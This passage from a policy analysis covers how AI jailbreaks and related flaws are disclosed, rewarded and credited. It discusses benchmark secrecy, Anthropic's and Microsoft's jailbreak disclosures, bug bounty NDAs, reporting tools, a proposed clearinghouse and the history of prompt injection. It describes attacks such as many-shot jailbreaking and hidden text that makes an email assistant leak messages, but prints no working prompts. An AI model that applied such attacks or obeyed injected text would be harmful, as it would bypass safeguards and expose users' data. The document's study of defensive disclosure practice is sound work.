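| Automated judge | Its stages, scoring rules and error rates | The models it consists of, their instructions and the thresholds for a decision |

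Maple and colleagues treated every decision to publish as irreversible, since MLCommons can't recall a result. They therefore judged each item by the worst harm it could realistically cause rather than the typical harm. For each type of harm, they considered how severe, widespread and reversible it could be, and how skilled the likely attackers were. They also asked whether the material had any lawful use and whether attackers mainly lacked information or physical materials. For weapons of mass destruction, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than averages across all the systems. An attacker could use a table of each chatbot's weaknesses on that subject to decide where to start.

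The conclusion was different for the sexual exploitation of children. Child-safety experts advised that results for each system would be valuable to organisations that respond to such abuse, so MLCommons expects to publish them in future. It adopted a member organisation's proposal that results this sensitive must come with margins of error. The benchmark can't yet provide these because its judge makes too many mistakes and gives only yes-or-no verdicts, and because the benchmark uses only 24 requests for each type of harm. MLCommons is withholding the detailed results for every type of harm, partly because they might be wrong.

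A second reason for secrecy, unrelated to attackers, is to keep test scores meaningful. If MLCommons published its prompts, developers could train their models on them and get better scores without making the models any safer.

An obvious objection to the policy is that it blocks independent checking. JailbreakBench, an earlier benchmark, requires people who submit results to release their attacks so that others can reproduce them. Outsiders can't reproduce MLCommons' results this way, and the judge's high error rate makes independent checking more important. If a system gets a surprising grade, its developer can't tell from the published material whether the model, the attack code or the judge was responsible.

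Maple and colleagues want reviewers to examine the stored evidence under controlled conditions, so that nobody has to rely on a developer's word. This could work as well as publication, and it would let reviewers see records that even open benchmarks may not release. So far, though, they report only that one member organisation examined the attack code, which isn't an outside review and could miss problems elsewhere. The policy also leaves out who decides which researchers are trusted.

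Outsiders can still check part of the result. Anyone can download the eight systems, the scoring rules are public, and researchers have published many similar attacks. A university could assemble its own set of attacks and see whether smaller systems again do worse. That would test the main finding but wouldn't reveal a mistake in MLCommons' code. MLCommons could answer most of the criticism by letting a few unaffiliated teams rerun the original test and publish whether they got the same numbers.

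### Warning rivals first, then publishing

The large developers published jailbreaks much more readily in 2024. That April, Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) described an attack that worked on the company's own models and on those of other companies. Before publishing the full paper, Anthropic had briefed competitors and academic researchers in confidence and put some protections in place.

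Anthropic gave four reasons for publishing the attack. It wanted other researchers to help find a fix, because the attack was hard to stop. It hoped to encourage a culture in which developers share such findings. The attack was so simple that somebody else would probably discover it soon. And Anthropic didn't think the models of the time posed "truly catastrophic risks", though future ones might, so it thought this was the time to work on the problem.

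The argument about rediscovery is sound if Anthropic meant that attackers would find the method themselves. If Anthropic meant that other researchers would publish it, Shevlane and Dafoe reject that excuse. The last reason, that a jailbreak would do little harm, could hold only while models were less capable. By 2026, with models as skilled at hacking as Mythos 5, Anthropic could no longer assume it.

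Microsoft followed a similar procedure in June 2024. According to its *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique*, Microsoft told the affected AI companies before publishing so that they could decide how to protect their products. The attack had worked on models from six other developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Microsoft then added the attack to its public toolkit PyRIT, which any company could use to check its own chatbot but attackers could also download.

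In both cases the companies warned their rivals before a formal channel existed. The Forum's members didn't sign their agreement until the following March. But the finder chose which companies to warn, and neither account gives the amount of notice before publication. A developer warned only the day before would have had little time to act.

### Announcing a weakness without the method

By 2026 companies had begun to publish some findings without the method. The clearest examples come from cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments, rather than from jailbreaks. In March 2026 Google announced that it had a much more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break a common type of encryption. It thought the algorithm was too dangerous to publish, so it instead released a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to convince others that a claim is true without revealing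 why.

The first attempt to reconcile secrecy and checking in this way went badly. Bischoff explains in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that a team led by Keegan Ryan found that the same proof system would also accept false claims. The researchers used it to "prove" that a computer could break the encryption without performing a type of operation it plainly needed. Google corrected the flaw in April, but the algorithm itself had stayed secret for only a few days. A similar proof for a jailbreak would be harder to construct, because somebody has to judge whether the chatbot's answer is dangerous.

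Anthropic has still published some attacks in detail. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two, one that weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and one that works on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody at risk. Publication also let outsiders check the work. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so Anthropic could send people the code. The AES result is much harder to verify because it saves an attacker some computing without breaking the cipher. Even a computer-checked proof needs an expert to confirm that it proves the right statement.

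In November Anthropic sent four papers on the mathematics behind newer encryption to several outside cryptographers, two weeks before publication. They concluded that the method needed far too much computing power to break the relevant standards in practice. But a rumour that AI had cracked the encryption used on the internet spread before the papers came out. Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It* recommends that independent groups issue short, dated updates that separate what they know from what must stay confidential, and tell people what to do.

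The US government then warned of a different discovery. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to newer encryption standards, calling the danger "a significant threat". In a joint statement with two other government bodies, it said recent AI advances were not an "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography in use. The Hindustan Times quoted both in *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Both statements can be true, since a serious danger may be some way off, but outsiders had no technical details to judge how far off it was.

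In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They are withholding the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said that the weaknesses don't affect the government's newer standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, and that they plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

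The case for withholding is much stronger here than for most jailbreaks. A developer needs to know how a jailbreak works to train a classifier against it, but a bank can switch to the encryption that already exists as a replacement without knowing how the old kind fails. Publishing the method would therefore add little to defence. The exposure would also be long. At the invented rates above, a 26-week switch would bring 52 attacks if the method stayed secret and 780 if it were published.

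Keeping the names of the algorithms secret is harder to defend on these grounds, because a bank that can't replace everything at once would like to know which systems to change first. The names would also tell attackers where to search, and the companies evidently thought this mattered more. Cryptographers who haven't seen the work can't judge whether the companies were right.

Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) reports, citing the New York Times, that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies' statement suggests that they are continuing. They argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time, and that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The last point comes from the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum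 computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She opposes slowing discovery but supports responsible disclosure when a finding threatens systems in use. She attributes the strength of modern cryptography largely to decades of open inquiry and attempts to break it. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her a commercial interest in the subject, but most cryptographers would probably agree with her about open scrutiny.

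The method may also not stay secret. According to the joint statement, two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, and American laboratories aren't the only ones doing such research. If a third laboratory can find them too, withholding the method protects only those who replace their encryption before that happens.

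## Can someone who finds an attack warn every company it affects?

When Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in cryptography, they could go straight to the US government. An independent researcher who finds a dangerous jailbreak has fewer options. Suppose a researcher discovers that the weather-forecast trick also gets several companies' chatbots to give detailed help with biological weapons, and wants every company to fix its model before anyone else learns the method. In late 2026, the researcher could try to warn them all, but would probably have to give up a reward of up to $50,000, and some of the companies might never reply.

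### What each company offers

Software companies often run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic run them for universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats. In July, OpenAI (2026) made its temporary bounty ongoing and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000. Both choose participants from applications and require them to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep certain information secret. Anthropic then gives its participants a set of harmful questions and free access to a copy of its latest model with the classifiers in use.

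Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe both programmes as covering chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons too, but the companies' announcements mention only biology. A researcher whose jailbreak produces instructions for making a nerve agent may therefore not qualify for either reward.

The channels for reporting other jailbreaks are worse. OpenAI's public bounty for safety problems, which opened in March 2026, accepts prompt injections that hijack another person's AI agent but excludes jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026). Google's bounty for AI flaws also excludes jailbreaks, and the company asks people to use the reporting buttons in its products instead, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Meta excludes them from its disclosure programme, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. xAI lists an e-mail address for safety problems.

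They tried some of these channels. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper e-mailed xAI a universal jailbreak, with partly blacked-out evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Google's buttons let the two of them mark an answer as unsafe but not explain the method behind it. Nobody acknowledged the report.

The table shows the latest known terms, which date from between March and August 2026.

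| Channel | Who can report, and what | NDA | Telling other developers | Telling governments or the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biological bounty | Accepted applicants; universal jailbreaks | Yes | No published exception | No published exception |
| Anthropic's biological bounty | Accepted applicants; universal jailbreaks | Yes | Only with Anthropic's consent | Only with Anthropic's consent |
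| Anthropic's cyber programme | Anyone; cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | No | Allowed | Allowed once the timing is agreed |
| Anthropic's e-mail address | Anyone; other jailbreaks | No | Anthropic encourages it | Anthropic asks to agree the timing |
| Google's reporting buttons | Any user; harmful answers | No | No agreement prevents it | No agreement prevents it |
| xAI's e-mail address | Anyone; jailbreaks | No | No agreement prevents it | No agreement prevents it |
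| Meta | No channel for jailbreaks | No | No agreement prevents it | No agreement prevents it |

The companies that offer researchers the least also restrict them the least. For example, someone who emails xAI has signed no agreement and can tell Google the same day.

### What a researcher gives up by signing

Participants in Anthropic's biological programme may reveal that it exists and that they take part, but they may not disclose any jailbreak without express consent, even one that Anthropic has already fixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which the ongoing programme replaced, put all prompts, answers, findings and communications under its NDA.

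On a strict reading, the researcher could collect $35,000 from Anthropic but couldn't then submit the same jailbreak to OpenAI for $50,000, or warn xAI for free. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the legal position ambiguous. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers ordinary security flaws, Anthropic asks people to report a flaw separately to every AI company it affects and promises never to restrict such reports. The researcher would need a lawyer to find out whether that promise still applies under the NDA, and most people would probably assume the contract they signed takes priority.

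Anthropic can pass the jailbreak on because it keeps the right to share or publish whatever participants submit. It could warn the other members of the Frontier Model Forum under their agreement, but the researcher might never learn whether it did, and xAI is not a member.

### A closed programme for biology and an open one for hacking

In July 2026, when Fable 5 returned after the government's restrictions, Anthropic invited security researchers to report cyber jailbreaks of the model through the bug-reporting platform HackerOne. Anyone can take part without an NDA. Participants are not paid, but they can report the same jailbreak to other companies and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

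Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic made this programme more open because it was under pressure, not because cyber jailbreaks are less dangerous. The timing supports their view, since the programme opened within weeks of the government's intervention. But the difference in danger may also be part of the explanation. A company can repair a flaw in its software, while nobody can take back instructions for making a pathogen. That is a good reason never to publish a biological jailbreak's exact prompt, but not to forbid the researcher from warning another developer whose model gives the same instructions.

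The open programme may struggle to attract skilled people because it doesn't pay them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic itself has warned that a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market if there are no well-paid legitimate channels. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports the reward OpenAI now offers for an exceptional flaw in its ordinary software, which is more than three times its reward for a universal biological jailbreak.

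Anthropic also holds other companies to disclosure deadlines that generally don't apply to reports it receives from outsiders. From January 2027, it will wait 30 days, down from 90, before publishing serious flaws it finds in other people's software, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). If nobody answers its first report, it will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days. Anthropic argues that another model is increasingly likely to find the same flaw, so secrecy no longer protects people for long.

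The case for telling the public is weaker for a jailbreak than for a software flaw, because users don't have to do anything when the developer fixes a chatbot. But other developers still have to act, and someone else may well rediscover the jailbreak, as with a software flaw.

### Why companies limit reports

Google argues that a reward programme doesn't suit jailbreaks and similar problems because they need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". OpenAI gave a similar reason on the bounty platform Bugcrowd, where it wrote that such problems are not separate bugs that engineers can fix directly. It asked people to report them through a different form.

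Google has also explained a practical difficulty. In Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, staff wrote that a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. If a reported attack fails, they can't tell whether the report is wrong, whether they made a mistake, or whether the attack works only about once in a hundred attempts. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of seeing it work at least once in $n$ attempts is

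$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If an attack works on 1% of attempts, staff need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work, but five are enough if it works half the time. This is probably one reason OpenAI requires prompt injections in its public bounty to work at least half the time.

This difficulty mostly affects unreliable tricks. Reliable universal jailbreaks are easy to confirm, so Google could accept them without spending much time on the rest. The argument about long-term work is also only partly right. Safety training may need years of research, but Peng and colleagues built good defences against whole classes of jailbreak from a few examples, and Anthropic trained a classifier against Amazon's jailbreak in less than three weeks. Long-term research also needs examples of attacks, and Google's buttons are a poor way to collect them.

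NDAs address a more serious danger, that a researcher will publish a jailbreak before the company has fixed its model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that this danger is real, but object that the agreements have no end date and cover attacks that no longer work. Once Anthropic has fixed its model, the remaining risk comes mostly from people using the jailbreak on other companies' models, and the NDA stops the researcher from warning those companies.

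They propose narrower agreements that would require researchers to keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but let them describe their work in general terms after a repair or an agreed period. Researchers could also tell governments and any other affected developer. These terms would reduce a company's safety very little, though the company would have somewhat less control over its reputation.

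Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that companies ignore some reports on purpose, because a record of a known danger could help someone sue them. They may be right, but having too few staff to handle reports would explain xAI's silence equally well. Some researchers prefer to post their jailbreaks on X, and when OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 bounty, most reactions on the technology forum Hacker News were critical. One commenter with relevant skills thought an NDA was too much to ask. A few comments can't show how many capable people stay away, but OpenAI could compare the number of applicants it accepts with the number who sign the NDA.

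Researchers who take no bounty can set their own rules. Transluce, an independent evaluator of AI systems, commits in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* to warning developers about universal jailbreaks before publication, while keeping its freedom to publish research about flaws. This policy is much closer to the usual practice with software than either biological bounty is.

### The dispute over Project Glasswing

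Some large companies faced a similar restriction when Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 with about 50 partners. The programme's terms required partners to keep their findings about software flaws inside it. According to Anthropic, some partners had asked for this because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and about becoming targets if attackers knew they were taking part.

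Smaller organisations outside the programme could be running the same software without knowing it is vulnerable. In May, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks. Anthropic had apparently begun telling partners about new terms the week before. Quartz reports that these terms let partners share findings, tools and code with regulators, industry groups, open-source maintainers and the public. Partners still have to allow time for repairs and avoid releasing details that attackers could use.

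The change mattered because partners were finding so many flaws. They found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their systems between April and July, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Even if only a small share of these were in widely used components, many other organisations would have had the same flaws.

Gottheimer's principle would apply equally to the NDA for biological jailbreaks, but Anthropic changed only the Glasswing terms. Partners such as Apple and JPMorgan have lawyers and influence, and a member of Congress took up the issue. An individual researcher who dislikes the biological programme's terms can only decline to join.

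### Legal protection for researchers

To test a chatbot's safeguards, a researcher has to ask it for things its developer forbids. The developer could close the researcher's account or, in principle, sue. Many software companies therefore offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who look for flaws in good faith and follow the rules.

Anthropic makes this promise in its bug bounty rules of May 2026, but lists jailbreaks as out of scope there. Its older general policy also excludes adversarial testing of models. Anthropic still invites people to e-mail jailbreaks in both documents, but gives a different address in each. A researcher could reasonably think Anthropic wouldn't sue someone who accepted the invitation, but the wording leaves some doubt, and Anthropic reserves the right to decide who acted in good faith.

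The promise also covers only legal action by Anthropic. Anthropic could still close the researcher's account, and the promise can't bind prosecutors or other companies. Our researcher has tested the weather-forecast trick on several models and would need a similar promise from each developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that the lack of clear protection may stop some people from reporting at all.

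Some content, including sexual images of children, is illegal to possess whatever the reason. A tester who accidentally gets a model to produce such content could commit an offence by attaching it to a report, and a company's safe harbour cannot change that.

### How common are these gaps?

Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined a much wider group of companies in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. Their 264 AI vendors, taken from product lists kept by the research company Gartner, included developers of large models, makers of AI applications and suppliers of training tools. They searched for each vendor's policy on reporting flaws and found that 96 vendors, or 36%, had no channel for reports. Only 48 mentioned flaws specific to AI.

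The vendors fell into three groups. The 46 "proactive" vendors, typically model providers, explained which AI flaws they would accept. Another 115 were "silent", accepting reports of flaws but not mentioning AI. The remaining 103 were "restrictive" and either rejected reports of AI flaws or had no channel for reports.

| Type of problem | Share of policies that accept reports |
|---|---|
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 90% |
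| Adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause mistakes) | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 17% |

These shares can't refer to all 264 vendors, since 27% would be 71 vendors and only 48 mentioned AI. So the share of all the vendors that accepts jailbreaks must be below one in five, and is probably closer to one in twenty. Piao and colleagues collected the policies before OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 programmes, but those affect only two vendors.

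The policies' coverage matches the companies' interests to some extent. Nine in ten policies cover model extraction, which threatens the vendor's own property. Vendors may leave out jailbreaks because these mainly threaten other people, or because they are harder to define and repair, as Google and OpenAI argue. The figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 prominent reporting systems run by developers, security agencies and incident databases. Only three let the reporter remain anonymous, nine allow public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organisations. Three of those eight are bug programmes at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which all exclude jailbreaks, so they are little help to a researcher who wants to warn several companies about one.

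The forms also differ widely. MITRE's has 53 fields, 15 of them required, while OpenAI's on Bugcrowd has seven. The MIT AI Risk Initiative estimates that filling in the forms to report one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to didn't know about the existing channels, and even more didn't know about public coordinators.

### One report for many companies

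FLARE-AI is a tool meant to reduce this work. Longpre and colleagues built it after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Frontier Model Forum. A reporter first answers a few questions about the type of problem, and the answers determine what the tool asks next. The longest version has 30 fields, but only six are compulsory. If the report involves sexual images of children, the tool directs the reporter to the authorities and doesn't accept the material.

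The reporter then gets a file in a standard format that computers can read. The tool uses the description to suggest recipients, such as the affected developers, security agencies and incident databases, and the reporter decides which should receive the file. The researcher with the weather-forecast trick could describe it once and select every company whose model it worked on. The reporter can also download the file and send it personally, without the tool storing or forwarding anything.

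When the tool launched in July 2026, it could forward reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For the others, it gave the reporter a file and a list of places to send it. Staff from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI advised on the design, but the developers had not promised to act on the reports. Until they do, the tool's main benefit is that reporters have less to type.

FLARE-AI's most useful link is to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated repairs of software flaws since 1988. CERT/CC takes reports from anyone, warns the affected software makers, arranges an embargo while they work on repairs and then publishes an advisory. Its staff will review reports from FLARE-AI and, if they think it justified, contact the affected developers and the companies that build products on their models, according to the university's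 *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. CERT/CC can also check whether other vendors' products have the same flaw. Lauren McIlvenny of the university's Software Engineering Institute points out that the person who finds a flaw usually doesn't do this.

CERT/CC can also press a slow software maker to fix a flaw, because the company cannot keep the flaw secret indefinitely. This would work less well for dangerous jailbreaks. If a developer ignored a warning about a jailbreak that gave help with biological weapons, CERT/CC could hardly publish the method. It could still publish the developer's name and the number of days since the warning, which might embarrass the developer into acting.

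### The proposed clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to handle jailbreak reports from submission to publication. It would accept reports all year round and check the senders' identities. It would then grade each report, with outside specialists checking the dangerous answers, and warn every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would get a limited embargo and could train their classifiers on shared sets of examples. Afterwards the clearinghouse would pay the finder a reward, help them publish with credit, and release figures on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long repairs took.

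Under Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal, our researcher would no longer have to choose between being paid and warning every affected company. The proposal would also produce the public figures that the Frontier Model Forum doesn't release, but it leaves several difficult questions open.

They suggest that the participating developers fund the rewards. If all of them paid the same fee, those with the weakest safeguards would get the most for their money. If each paid for the jailbreaks that worked on its own model, those same developers would pay the most and have a reason to leave. The costs could also become hard to control. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 with FAR.AI's software cost as little as $58. At Anthropic's top rate, somebody with similar software could repeatedly turn $58 into $35,000. To prevent this, the clearinghouse would need to pay only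 once for each family of attacks, or pay less for models that are easy to break.

0DIN, the bounty programme backed by Mozilla, already operates commercially. It pays $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's guardrails, according to its *Program Scope*. Its staff turn confirmed findings into tests and detection tools for paying customers, according to the CyberSecTools directory entry *0DIN AI Bug Bounty*. Selling to these customers makes 0DIN less dependent on developers, but its rewards are far below theirs, and it earns money by supplying information about attacks. Public funding would avoid both problems, although developers in other countries might doubt that a body funded by the US government would warn them as quickly as American companies.

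Identity checks would make it harder for criminals to use the clearinghouse, but they would put off people who want to remain anonymous. They could also exclude people because of where they live. Anthropic's policies already don't protect residents of countries under US sanctions, who can also find jailbreaks.

Choosing the recipients is harder. A jailbreak that works on Claude may also work on models from DeepSeek or Moonshot, two of the companies that US agencies accuse of distilling American models. If the clearinghouse sent them the prompt, it would be giving them a working attack on those American models. If it left them out, their users would stay vulnerable. Microsoft faced a similar problem with its Chinese security partners and now gives them general descriptions instead of working code. The clearinghouse could do the same, since a good description may be enough for a developer that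 can write its own examples.

The clearinghouse would hold jailbreaks for all the leading models in one place, including many that nobody had yet fixed. Criminals have already collected flaw reports from HackerOne, and CERT, a respected coordinator, also had leaks in its early years. Some private collections are already valuable. After the government restricted Fable 5, 0DIN wrote that it had already held 11 jailbreaks for the model.

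Staff could reduce the risk by encrypting each prompt so that only the affected developers could read it, and deleting their own copy once the repairs were finished. But they could then no longer test old methods on new models, which is what 0DIN uses its catalogue for. As a compromise, they could keep old prompts on computers with no internet connection and delete the most dangerous biological ones.

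Anyone who pays for reports of flaws now has to deal with too many of them, including some written by AI. Google receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as it did in 2023, according to its *Expanding Transparency*. In October 2026 it stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products until at least the end of the year, because most of the automated reports were invalid, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*. A jailbreak is easier to check than most software flaws, since a computer can run the prompt on every model and record the answers. But for biology, an expert has to decide whether an answer is dangerous, and there are few such experts. The clearinghouse could ask them to review only prompts that had already worked on several models, since those are also the prompts for which it matters most that a single report reaches every company.

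## How do the people who devise a technique get credit for it?

A researcher who privately warns every affected company gets no public credit until someone discloses the work. In the meantime, someone else can find the same jailbreak, post it and become known as its inventor. Recognition can lead to jobs and to invitations from better bounty programmes, so a researcher who expects to lose the credit by keeping quiet has a reason to publish first and warn the companies later. Barton-Cooper and Gleave list the wish for attention among the reasons why frustrated researchers publish flaws openly.

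### How much do bug hunters care about credit?

The best evidence comes from people who look for flaws in ordinary software. For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 56 bug hunters to list everything that affected their work. They reduced the answers to 54 factors, had 159 hunters rate them, and interviewed 24 people about their reasons.

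They did not average the ratings, because the gap between "very" and "extremely" important may not equal the gap between "moderately" and "very". Instead they looked only at which of two factors each person rated higher, and used the results to estimate a worth, $\pi$, for every factor. The probability that a hunter prefers factor $j$ to factor $k$ is

$$\frac{\pi_j}{\pi_j + \pi_k}$$

| Benefit of bug hunting | Worth |
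|---|---|
| Money | 0.191 |
| Learning | 0.170 |
| Enjoyment | 0.140 |
| Protection from legal action | 0.118 |
| Flexible work | 0.095 |
| Career | 0.091 |
| Community | 0.071 |
| Helping others | 0.062 |
| Reputation | 0.048 |
| Rewards other than money, such as merchandise | 0.013 |

By this formula, hunters would prefer money to reputation about 80% of the time. The result surprised Akgul and colleagues because earlier research had suggested that reputation might matter as much as money.

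"Reputation" means things like points on a bounty platform or a following. Hunters rated careers separately, and almost twice as highly as reputation. But some also needed a reputation to earn money. Nine interviewees said that companies don't take hunters without one seriously, and five said that theirs brought them invitations to private programmes. Losing credit could therefore hurt even a hunter who cares little about fame.

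Published reports were more popular than reputation. Eighteen of the 24 interviewees said they learned from other people's reports, and hunters rated the ability to read them as the third most useful feature of a bounty platform. If researchers do learn this way, a rule that keeps old jailbreaks secret for ever also stops others from learning from them.

These results may not apply fully to jailbreaks. The researchers collected their first answers in 2019 and found most of the 159 raters through public bug reports, so nearly all of them already had some credit. People who ignore bounties and post jailbreaks on social media may care much more about attention. Still, only three interviewees were content with reputation alone, which is a further reason to doubt that Anthropic's unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks will attract enough skilled people.

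### What each form of recognition records

Researchers can already gain recognition in several ways, but few of them show who devised a technique and when.

| Form of recognition | What it records | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| CVE entry, in the public catalogue of software flaws | Who found and reported a flaw in a particular product | Who devised the technique behind it |
| MITRE ATLAS case study | The steps of one attack, with references to accounts of it | Anyone whom those accounts don't name |
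| Company's list of thanks | People who helped that company | The technique, and whether somebody else found it earlier |
| Paper | Authors, method and date | Earlier private reports, unless the authors mention them |
| Competition ranking | Each contestant's score | Which contestant devised which attack |
| Name of a technique | The idea, in a form people remember | The originator |

A list of thanks costs a company almost nothing. Piao and colleagues note that disclosure programmes without bounties can still offer recognition and some legal protection. But a company that doesn't accept jailbreak reports won't credit anyone for them.

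Competition organisers record every attempt, so they could give more exact credit than they usually do. A ranking by total score could place a contestant who devised one of Gray Swan's universal attacks below someone who efficiently copied well-known tricks. Organisers could publish a second list of people who introduced new methods, without publishing the methods.

### Why most jailbreaks have no CVE entry

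CVE entries are the closest thing conventional security has to a standard record of who found what. lmodel's *Enum*, an unofficial guide to the CVE data format, lists the roles that an entry can credit. A finder identifies the flaw, a reporter notifies the company, and separate roles cover checking the flaw, coordinating the response, and writing or testing the repair.

Most jailbreaks don't fit the CVE catalogue. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability as a weakness that harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a product, or conditions that allow the "violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". A jailbreak violates a policy, but it is unclear whether a ban on explaining nerve agents is a *security* policy. Lawyers face the same kind of question under the 2015 Act on sharing threat information.

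Another rule, which is harder to get round, advises against an entry for an attack that only evades detection unless, for example, the product explicitly claims to detect that pattern. A safeguard classifier is a detector, so a prompt that evades it would normally be excluded. The exception might apply if the developer had advertised protection against that specific jailbreak.

The developer also usually gets the first chance to decide whether a flaw gets a CVE entry. If the flaw is already public and the developer refuses, or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation takes over. If it is still secret, the person who wants the entry has to go through a dispute procedure. OpenAI can issue CVE numbers for its own products. Its policy (OpenAI, 2025) promises credit to outside researchers and covers technical flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability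 of its systems, software or data. A jailbreak that produces only a forbidden answer is unlikely to meet that test.

Organisations also aren't allowed to number a flaw that nobody expects to publish, so a jailbreak under a permanent secrecy agreement can't have an entry. These rules date from 2024, and a later version, the CVE Program's *CNA Rules v4.2.0*, may differ in detail.

The CVE programme's 2024 rules forbid refusing an entry solely because of the type of technology, so the use of AI does not in itself rule one out. A prompt injection is more likely to get an entry than a jailbreak. A working group on AI told the CVE Board, which oversees the programme, that most problems arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models. If hidden text makes an email assistant leak private messages, for example, the person who finds this can reasonably ask for an entry.

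A CVE entry would credit someone for finding a flaw in one product, not for devising the technique. In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) lists 14 products in which people reported versions of the same trick for leaking private data through images. The first report was for ChatGPT in April 2023 and the last was for another OpenAI product in February 2025. The CVE rules recommend separate entries for products that don't share the vulnerable code, so 14 entries could name 14 finders without showing who thought of the trick.

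### Who discovered prompt injection?

Prompt injection shows how several people can have a fair claim to the same idea. It became famous in September 2022, but the AI security company Preamble had reported it privately in May.

| Date in 2022 | Event | Public at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May | Preamble emails OpenAI about the attack | No |
| 13 May | A Twitter user called @himbodhisattva asks whether a "prompt-injection attack" is possible | Yes |
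| 5 September | Preamble's researchers post a paper on the weakness | Yes |
| 11 or 12 September | The data scientist Riley Goodside demonstrates the attack on Twitter | Yes |
| 12 September | Willison calls it "prompt injection" on his blog | Yes |
| 22 or 23 September | Preamble makes its report to OpenAI public | Yes |

Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) reproduces the company's first email to OpenAI and says that OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble sent more examples the next day, then did not mention the report publicly for more than four months.

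Two of the dates are uncertain by about a day. On 12 September, Willison wrote in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) that Goodside had posted "yesterday", but the copy of Goodside's post in the AI Incident Database's *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) is dated 12 September. Time zones could explain the difference. Preamble says it made its report public on 22 September, but its researcher Jon Cefalu gave the date as "today" in a comment on the blog Schneier on Security (2022) late on 23 September.

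In that comment Cefalu claimed to have been the first to discover the problem. By then, Goodside already had much of the credit. The Decoder wrote that Goodside "first became aware of the problem". Later that year Selvi (2022) gave a more accurate account in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, written for the security firm NCC Group, which credited Cefalu with reporting the problem to OpenAI and Goodside with making it public.

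Secrecy only partly explains why Preamble lost public priority. Its paper, *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (Branch, Cefalu and colleagues, 2022), appeared about a week before Goodside's demonstration, but it described the weakness in academic language. Its summary did not mention the report to OpenAI or give the weakness a memorable name. Willison added a link to the paper at the end of his post after someone mentioned it on a technology forum. Goodside's examples were short enough for any reader to try, which probably did more for his reputation than the date of his demonstration.

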